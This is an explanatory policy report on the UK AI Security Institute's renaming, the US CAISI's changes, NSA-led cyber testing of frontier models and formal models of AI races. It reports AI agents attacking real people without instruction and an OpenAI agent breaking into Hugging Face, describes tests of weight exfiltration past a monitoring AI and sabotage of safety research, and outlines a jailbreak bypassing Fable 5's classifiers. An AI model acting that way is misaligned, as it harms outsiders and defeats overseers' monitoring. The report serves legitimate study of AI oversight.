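The Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI serve society, objected to the narrower remit. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out, Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Birtwistle accepted that national security was an essential duty of government, but argued that AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment still needed study and that nobody had said who would now do it. He also pointed out that the Bengio report, which Kyle would cite in his letter, treats discrimination as a well-established harm of AI.

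Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now, an American research institute critical of the technology industry, had a different worry. She read the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was preparing to use frontier models in defence and intelligence. She argued that such models have security vulnerabilities of their own, and that an adversary might extract the sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility of the institute investigating these risks, but feared that the models would be declared safe too early after superficial checks "under the banner of security". She called for independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. The press release that announced the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to look for uses of Anthropic's AI in public services.

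Birtwistle's objection would no longer apply if another body took up the subjects the institute dropped. Khlaaf's objection concerns how rigorous and independent the institute's tests are, so it would apply even if the institute had kept every subject. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, sided with Birtwistle and called the change a downgrade, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards* (2025).

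Some critics wanted a broader view of risk, but Bhatti would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using the technology. She wrote *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI. An OECD analyst's entry in a database of AI policies, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), records the new name as reflecting a *broader* mandate that covers both safety and security. That description is hard to reconcile with the explicit exclusion of bias, but it fits the range of work the institute went on to do.

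### Alignment and loss of control after the renaming

In May 2025, three months after the announcement, the institute published a research agenda showing how it was organised. The table compares the agenda and the institute's later work with the November 2023 plan.

| Area | Plan in 2023 | Work since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks and disinformation | Teams for cyber misuse, dual-use science and crime |
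| Safeguards | Attacks on models' protections | A safeguards team, prize competitions for jailbreakers, joint work with the companies |
| Loss of control | Tests for deception and self-replication | Teams for autonomous systems, control and alignment; a £27 million grant fund |
| Influence on people and society | Tests for persuasion and effects on democracy | Teams for human influence and societal resilience |
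| Bias and discrimination | Planned tests; tools to check training data | No team |

Three teams now dealt with the possibility that an AI system might itself be the source of danger. The autonomous systems team measured how close models were to being able to escape control. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, the team broke feared outcomes, such as a model copying itself across the internet, into the smaller skills a model would need, then built 50 tasks to test those skills individually. In one task, a model had to smuggle out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI noticing.

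The control team assumed that a model might be misaligned and asked how to stop it from doing damage anyway. For example, a company that wants to use an AI agent on its own code might have to show that the agent won't leak secrets. The team sketched the argument the company would need, which depends on all three of its steps. First, a red team must have brought out the model's full ability to steal data. Second, the company's monitoring and restrictions must work at least as well in real use as in the test. Third, the company must be cautious when it predicts the chance of a leak from the test results. The team also wanted to borrow from conventional security, which has long experience with employees who turn against their employer.

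The alignment team's work would have been the least familiar to a police force or defence ministry. The team wanted to ensure that AI systems stay honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence", that is, beyond human-level general ability. Its initial approach was to look for mathematical proofs that a model will be honest if its training has fully converged, meaning that more training would no longer change the result. Such a proof is useful only with evidence that training does converge, so the team also ran experiments on convergence.

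Grant funding also grew. Before the renaming, the institute had opened one grant scheme, on AI's risks to society at large, and chose 20 projects for awards of up to £200,000. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, it opened a second scheme, the Challenge Fund, in March 2025. This also offered up to £200,000 per project, for work on safety and security problems such as cyberattacks and weak safeguards. The Alignment Project followed in July 2025, with more than £15 million and grants of up to £1 million for alignment and control alone.

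By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It had drawn more than 800 applications from 42 countries and made 60 awards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One went to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Two Stanford researchers received another for work on making the results of training easier to predict. Not all of the £27 million was British public money, since companies, charities and the Canadian and Australian governments also contributed. But the institute ran the fund, which it had created five months after dropping "safety" from its name.

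Growth on this scale may not continue. The AI Security Institute had promised to take new applications in summer 2026. It now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme is unlikely that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The blog gives a rough measure of output. In the year before the renaming, one or two of its roughly 25 posts were mainly about loss of control. Between the renaming and late October 2026, about 18 of 72 were, or a quarter. This count depends on judgements about titles and summaries, and it somewhat exaggerates the change, because a new institute uses many of its early posts to introduce itself and some early test results also touched on autonomy. But no reasonable way of sorting the posts would show a decline. The later ones include alignment tests of several Claude models, tests of whether models would sabotage safety research,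 and attacks on the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents.

The most recent work in this line, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, appeared on 2 December 2026. A developer that can't be sure its agent is aligned can have a second model read the agent's actions, and often the reasoning it writes before acting, and block anything dangerous. This works only if the second model can detect dangerous behaviour. During the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make such detection possible. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. They also state that "Alignment is not solved" and call oversight a critical part of "AI safety", nearly 22 months after the institute dropped "safety" from its name.

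### Why the new name did so little to alignment research

One change was that researchers could describe the same work in the language of security. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, written for applicants to the Alignment Project, asks how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security" (control) and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions (alignment). Officials who don't know either term can still see why a security institute would ask both questions.

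In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its security, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). When an AI agent attacks outsiders without being instructed to, that is both an alignment failure and a cyber incident, so the episode also gave the institute good reason to treat misalignment as part of its own work.

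The institute also became much larger. It had two dozen researchers in February 2024, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024), and has since recruited more than 100 technical staff, enough to add work on crime without giving up work on alignment. A smaller institute might have had to choose, so the British result is weak evidence of what a renaming does when money is short. Alignment research might also have grown even faster under the old name.

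### What happened to work on social harms

Bias and discrimination have not returned as topics. None of the six risk areas in the 2025 agenda covers them, nor does any of the 72 later posts, judging by their titles and summaries.

Research on other social questions continued, and some of it expanded. The human influence team ran large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, which *Science* published in December 2025. It also studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how the wording of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter, and whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when a user asks. The agenda added societal resilience as an activity for 2025, covering over-reliance on AI, unstable markets and threats to the economy from changes in the labour market.

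Birtwistle's prediction therefore came true for bias but only partly for jobs. In February 2026 the institute published a pilot study on how much AI models raise workers' productivity in common tasks, which is an economic question but a different one from who loses work. The subjects the institute kept are ones that could affect large parts of the population at once or that an adversary could exploit. Unfair treatment of one job applicant or benefit claimant fits neither description, however common it is.

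Kyle told critics that his department would look after bias, but that department no longer exists. A new prime minister split up its functions in July 2026. The AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister, according to the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The fact sheet also shows where online safety and misinformation policy went, but it does not mention work on bias in AI, which another ministry may have inherited.

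### The American institute becomes CAISI

The American institute's language began to change before its name did. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST, the institute's parent agency, had sent revised terms to the companies, universities and non-profits in its AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it looked for in members, and asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". Britain had told its institute not to work on bias, whereas the Trump administration kept the word but changed its meaning from discrimination against groups of people to political slant in a model's answers. The consortium's name also changed in May 2026.

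A name without "safety" had already been proposed in 2024, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsored a bipartisan bill to set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". But in May 2025 the administration was considering a name that kept the word, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. An early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. If officials could give nearly the same duties to a body with "safety" in its name, the final name was probably a political signal more than a description of the work.

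On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him as complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The tasks that follow are nonetheless mostly about national security. CAISI was to:

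- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- assess the abilities of American and adversary AI systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- help industry to develop voluntary standards;
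- represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had already included much of this. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

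Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka took the opposite view in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (2025). The original institute was based on the premise that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety", and its missions included working with other countries to reduce risk. Carvão and colleagues thought the renamed institute put speed and competitiveness first. They conceded that security is easier to measure than safety, but thought it might be too narrow, because "safety" also implies a commitment to limit long-term and systemic harm.

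Comparing the task list with Biden's memorandum partly supports each side. The weapons and cyber tests remained, as did the voluntary agreements. But Biden had also asked for tests of whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the building of other dangerous models, and neither appears in the 2025 list. The words "such as" mean the list could still include them, but "demonstrable" makes that less likely, since loss of control was the least demonstrated of the risks at the time. The search for covert malicious behaviour resembles research on deceptive models, but Lutnick directed it at adversaries' systems.

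CAISI's published work with its British counterpart fits this change of direction. In November and December 2024, the two institutes jointly tested two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its cyber abilities were behind those of the leading American closed models. Three joint tests don't show what the centre did with the rest of its time, and outsiders have little other evidence because it has since stopped publishing its findings.

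### A third name and a small budget

In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) explains this change in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* and notes that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The new name does not indicate that the centre now studies superhuman systems.

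The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, even though the leading American AI companies are far larger than any in Britain. The first round of the Alignment Project, including money from outside donors, was worth more than twice the American centre's annual budget.

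The centre's staffing has been unstable too. It hired a director in April 2026, but the administration fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also been acting director, other staff have left, and officials have begun to report informally to a White House office. Britain's institute has been more stable under its director, Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, according to an encyclopedia entry, *AI Security Institute*.

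When Axios reported on the draft name in May 2025, it suggested that NIST's resources would be a better indicator of the administration's priorities than the name. The comparison with Britain supports this. Both governments dropped "safety" but continued testing for weapons and cyber risks. The British institute had a large staff and a minister who kept loss of control in its remit, and it expanded its alignment research. The American institute, with an eighth of the money and no permanent leader, has not shown that it can do the same.

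### The international network

The institutes' shared network also dropped "safety" from its name. Governments created it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to share resources and run joint tests. By February 2026 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", which may have made it easier for members with different names and priorities to accept.

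It also describes fairly well what the members do together. In July 2025 they published a joint exercise on testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul to continue work on good evaluation practice. An American centre devoted to standards and a British institute devoted to security can cooperate on measurement without agreeing on what the measurements are for.

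Canada and Australia still call their bodies AI Safety Institutes, and both helped pay for Britain's alignment grants. Britain still uses the word "safety" abroad, as in its June 2026 joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security".

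## What is gained and lost when model testing moves to security agencies?

When model testing moves to security agencies, it is done by people who know how real attackers work and can store dangerous material safely, but the results become hard for anyone else to check. The United States began moving tests this way in June 2026, when President Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the power to decide which AI models count as especially dangerous. So far the losses are easier to document than the gains, partly because secrecy would hide the gains too.

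### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its third section, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark. This is a secret set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
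2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building reaches the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

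Every step is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company could hand over a model for only a week and still comply. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly got him to pull it at the last minute by warning that heavy regulation would slow the country in its race with China. Michelle Nie recounts this in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS's line-by-line commentary on the order.

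The order doesn't mention CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, though it requires the agencies to consult NIST, CAISI's parent body. A month earlier, CAISI's role had seemed to be growing. It had announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department soon removed the announcement from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that CAISI had been instructed to take it down while the White House worked out the executive order.

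### What a hacking score leaves out

The benchmark measures whether a model can break into computers, but not whether it would do so without being told to, deceive its testers or resist correction, which is what alignment researchers most want to know. Biden's 2023 order listed evasion of human control among the abilities that made a model dangerous, but Trump's order has no equivalent provision.

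A high benchmark score would have shown that the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face had the skill to do it, but not that it would try. Such scores are still useful as a filter, because a model that can't hack can't do this kind of damage. But they don't reveal the danger from a model that is mediocre at hacking and very good at misleading its supervisors.

James Sanders, one of the CNAS commentators, notes that the benchmark also omits biological risks and models that a company uses only internally. The government's 30 days come before a planned release, so they never apply to a model with no release date. Sanders thinks this could encourage companies to keep more models in-house for research and development. The exemption for internal use matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own test.

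In October Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Such reports may alert the government to cases like OpenAI's, but only after they happen.

### The model the government suspended

In a July briefing on the order, the Congressional Research Service mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model. The case began on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems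 that detect and block dangerous cyber requests.

Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

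The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Amazon reportedly shared the report with the administration, and the White House worried that China could gain access to the model, according to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass did not give attackers any new capability.

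Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often than before. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

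There was no legal contradiction in using the word "approve" under an order that disclaims preclearance, though the word is odd. Trump's disclaimer means only that the section on frontier models doesn't authorise a licensing system. It doesn't stop an agency from using other laws, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing authority. A developer can refuse the voluntary tests, but it has to consider what else the government could do. Caleb Withers made this point at CNAS nine days before the suspension, using Anthropic's existing dispute with the Pentagon as his example.

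In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) went further, reporting that the administration now dictated which companies could use the newest models. In the same article, a White House official replied that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That answer is hard to reconcile with what happened to Fable 5 in June.

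The government gave no public reasons for the order, so observers offered their own, several of which Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Some saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or extreme caution about security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for advertising its product as if it were a weapon. Ball also speculated that some people who worry about existential risk might welcome the order because it could slow AI development.

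Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Less for outsiders to read

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre continued to publish some research, although by November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News said it had stopped. NIST's list of the centre's work includes assessments of three Chinese models published after the reported halt: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It also includes guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much a model helps its users. The list includes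 no report from this period devoted to an American model.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models also seem to have become narrower. Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study how far the models follow Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing such findings.

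The voluntary framework for American models is even less visible. A White House official said agencies had finished it by the 1 August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but the administration had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

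There are good reasons to hide the test questions, but it is less clear why the procedure should be hidden from a company that wants to know what it is volunteering for or a hospital that wants to become a trusted partner.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings that displease the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions. Since the arrangement is informal and both sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how much influence it gives the White House over test results. But the centre's leaders had little protection from the White House even before the arrangement began, as the firing of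 a director in April showed.

### Britain at the back of the queue

On 24 September *Politico* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official explaining why: "Because they're American companies". The official added that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models.

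This makes some sense. A model that finds software flaws will find them in American systems too, and each additional group with early access increases the risk of a leak before anyone fixes them. But British testers, unlike ordinary customers, had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June, alongside American officials and private firms. The request also sidelined the better-funded of the two government testers.

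Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access. The dispute was short. According to The Straits Times, the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, although neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had confirmed this when the story appeared. British access to American models had always depended on the companies' consent, and the episode showed that it also depends on Washington's.

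Other allies had similar worries. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS noted in June that Canada, Australia and New Zealand, close intelligence partners of the United States, had only that week gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April. He thought allies might end up pleading with Silicon Valley and Washington for tools to protect their own networks.

### How good is the case for security agencies?

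An agency such as the NSA knows things about attackers that it can't tell a civilian laboratory. It can also build test problems from attacks that have never appeared online, so that a model can't have memorised the answers during training. The results also need protection, because if a model discovers a working attack during a test, others could use it until somebody fixes the flaw. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, still called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class".

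The Fable 5 case, the best documented so far, offers little evidence of these advantages. The tip came from a private company's researchers. By Anthropic's account, the government gave it only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass, and CAISI, not the NSA, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and the agencies may have had good reasons that they had to keep secret, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

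The case does show the value of authority. The government took a model that had hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's count, off the market three days after its release. No university or non-profit tester could have done that. But this power came from export law and belonged to the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI. The NSA's director can only designate a model under the order, and the developer then decides whether to share it. So the need for authority is a reason to connect testers to an agency that can act on their findings, whether or not that agency does intelligence work.

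Security agencies offer the advantage of secure facilities, but the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. Moving testing to these agencies also doesn't guarantee enough funding. CAISI has very little money for the job, but CISA, one of the security agencies that now share it, has lost about a third of its staff since 2025 and faces a proposed cut of $707 million, according to Nie.

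### How good is the case for open testing?

One argument for openness is that testers make mistakes, which other people can find only if they can see what the testers did. For example, CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the Chinese model's hacking ability on a par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier. The assessment includes appendices on method, and the accompanying summary from NIST (2026) shows margins of error. A specialist who doubts the result can use these details to examine it.

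Publication also lets elected politicians ask better questions. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna quoted this finding to Lutnick in August and asked what the department would do about future Chinese models. Congress had no comparable document on Fable 5. CAISI's researchers agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but the public knows this only from Anthropic, whose safeguards they were testing.

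The usual objection is that publishing test results helps attackers choose a tool or helps developers train for the test. This is a good reason to keep exact questions and working attacks secret, but not everything else. Sanders calls it unusual to classify a whole benchmarking process, because testers routinely hide their questions while publishing their methods and results, including for cyber risks. AISI, for example, describes its short cyber tasks, which have four levels of difficulty, and its longer simulated attacks on whole networks. It also publishes how open-weight models perform.

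American officials have published hacking scores for American models. The Decoder reported that in the Kimi K3 assessment, leading American models achieved a full exploit in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none. If officials could safely publish those scores to show the size of the American lead, they would need another reason to withhold similar scores from a report on an American model alone.

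Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the threshold for a covered frontier model. As more companies learn to build powerful models, a fixed threshold will cover a growing share of them, while a rising one will cover only the leaders. Sanders thinks a classified process gives officials more freedom to adjust the threshold but also requires much more trust that they are choosing fairly. A company that suspects unfair treatment can't compare its score with a rival's.

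Open testing also has a weakness, because a civilian agency is not necessarily independent. CAISI belongs to a department whose secretary answers to the president, and it stopped publishing some of its work when officials told it to. Its credibility also suffers because only its reports on Chinese models survived. Budd praised CAISI for highlighting "in a public fashion" how Chinese models compare with American ones, but a foreign buyer may see a government that publishes mainly its competitors' test results. Putting the NSA in charge won't reassure that buyer, and Daniel Remler of CNAS worries that giving the job to an intelligence agency sends the wrong message to allies considering American technology.

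### Proposals for outside checks

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a public scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same things. Anthropic had a stake in that result when it designed the scale, so another body would need to test and apply it. Still, a published scale would let outsiders compare the government's responses to different models.

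In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the benchmark and decides which models meet it, with no outsider equipped to catch errors. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts, already have secure facilities and staff who understand both AI and cybersecurity, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

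Liu's second proposal is for NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners based on what an organisation does. These partners get early access to the best tools for defending their networks. The order contains no criteria for choosing them, so a bank or power company can't tell whether it qualifies or why a competitor was chosen.

Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres are already under contract. Sacks would probably disagree. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, he warned that America would lose the AI race "if we bog ourselves down". The assessor would also have to fit its work into a window that industry had already helped to shorten. Remler addresses the same problem by proposing that CAISI at least co-lead the process, which would use existing expertise without adding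 another institution. But this would also bring back CAISI's staffing troubles and its exposure to the White House.

The research centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so under Liu's plan the department would choose the body that checks one of its own agencies. That body could catch a badly designed test or a wrong score, but it would be less able to object if officials used a sound test selectively. Liu's plan would also leave the benchmark limited to hacking. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners is the easier reform to defend, since it would reveal no test questions or attack methods.

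## Does rivalry between states reduce spending on safety?

In most formal models of an AI race, rivalry makes developers less careful, but this result depends on assumptions that don't always hold. The real-world evidence is stronger for safety rules than for safety spending. Since January 2025, American officials have cited competition with China as a reason to remove safety requirements, and some AI companies have cited it when asking for fewer requirements. Anthropic, however, has used the same rivalry to argue for more government testing. Companies publish little about their safety spending, so outsiders can't say with confidence whether rivalry has reduced it.

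Politicians often call the contest between the United States and China an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, found that scholars mostly avoid the term because AI has many uses besides weapons. Many prefer "technology race". The danger in such a race may come from the technology itself, even if the states never fight.

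### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

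A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins as long as they do so safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The difference between them is the lead. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only with a safety level below s − lead. By going just under that level, it wins and can expect a payoff of about s − lead. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Undercutting therefore pays when

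s − lead > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead/e.

So the leader can afford a safety level of lead/e, or complete safety if lead/e is 1 or more. With any more caution than that, it would tempt the laggard to cut corners and overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Some examples:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
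| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0 | anything above 0 | 0 | 100% |

A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the speed a team could gain by abandoning all its precautions. The percentages follow from the model's rules and are not forecasts. But they show that a disaster can happen without anyone being ignorant or reckless, because both teams in the model know the risk exactly and each chooses the precautions that serve it best given what the other is doing.

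Armstrong and colleagues also describe how real teams might reach this point. Each cuts back a little on safety, sees the other do the same, and cuts back again. In their model, less enmity always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

One might expect that teams would race less if they knew where they stood. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite in many cases. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill decides the race, and when it is low, a team can gain more by taking risks. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

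| Conditions | No knowledge | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters most, enmity is maximal (µ = 3, e = 1) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Risk-taking matters most, enmity is moderate (µ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has less reason to take risks. The order of the other two columns differs between the rows. If teams know only their own capability, only weak ones take large risks, and a weak team wins only when every team is weak, which rarely happens if skill varies widely. If everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader will cut its precautions when the runner-up is close behind.

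Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption and got a more reassuring answer. In the older model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, through a number m that measures how decisive a small advantage is. State 1, with score k₁, beats state 2, with score k₂, with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

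A lead matters more when m is higher. If state 1 is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when m = 1 and 88% of the time when m = 10. When the gap between states is public knowledge, some states learn that they are far apart and ease off, while others learn that they are close and drastically cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the easing off usually has the larger effect, so making the gap public is safer than keeping it private unless small leads almost decide the race.

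One historical example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The Americans did not know how close Germany was to building its own. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

A government may also want to know whether its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop. Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's future profits by 2% but carry a 3% risk of a disaster that ends all profits. Each firm would rather stop, provided the other does too. If each sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where continuing alone is no longer worth the risk. If they find out too slowly, both may race for ever, which makes disaster certain.

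Trust between rivals also matters. Fudenberg and Koh examined a special case in which each firm would prefer to stop at once if its rival did. They found that disaster is certain if each strongly suspects the other of being irrational and unable to stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, since a firm may wait to see its rival stop first. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh note that it may also apply to states such as the United States and China.

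These results are compatible because publishing how advanced each side is can make a close race worse, while proving that one side has stopped can help end it.

### When better safety tools lead to riskier systems

Safety research could also fail to make a race safer if developers respond by taking more risk. Suppose a company will accept a 10% risk of disaster, and a new technique lowers the risk of its planned system from 10% to 5%. The company could build that system at the lower risk, or build a more powerful one that brings the risk back to 10%. If its rivals have the same technique, it may feel it has to build the more powerful system.

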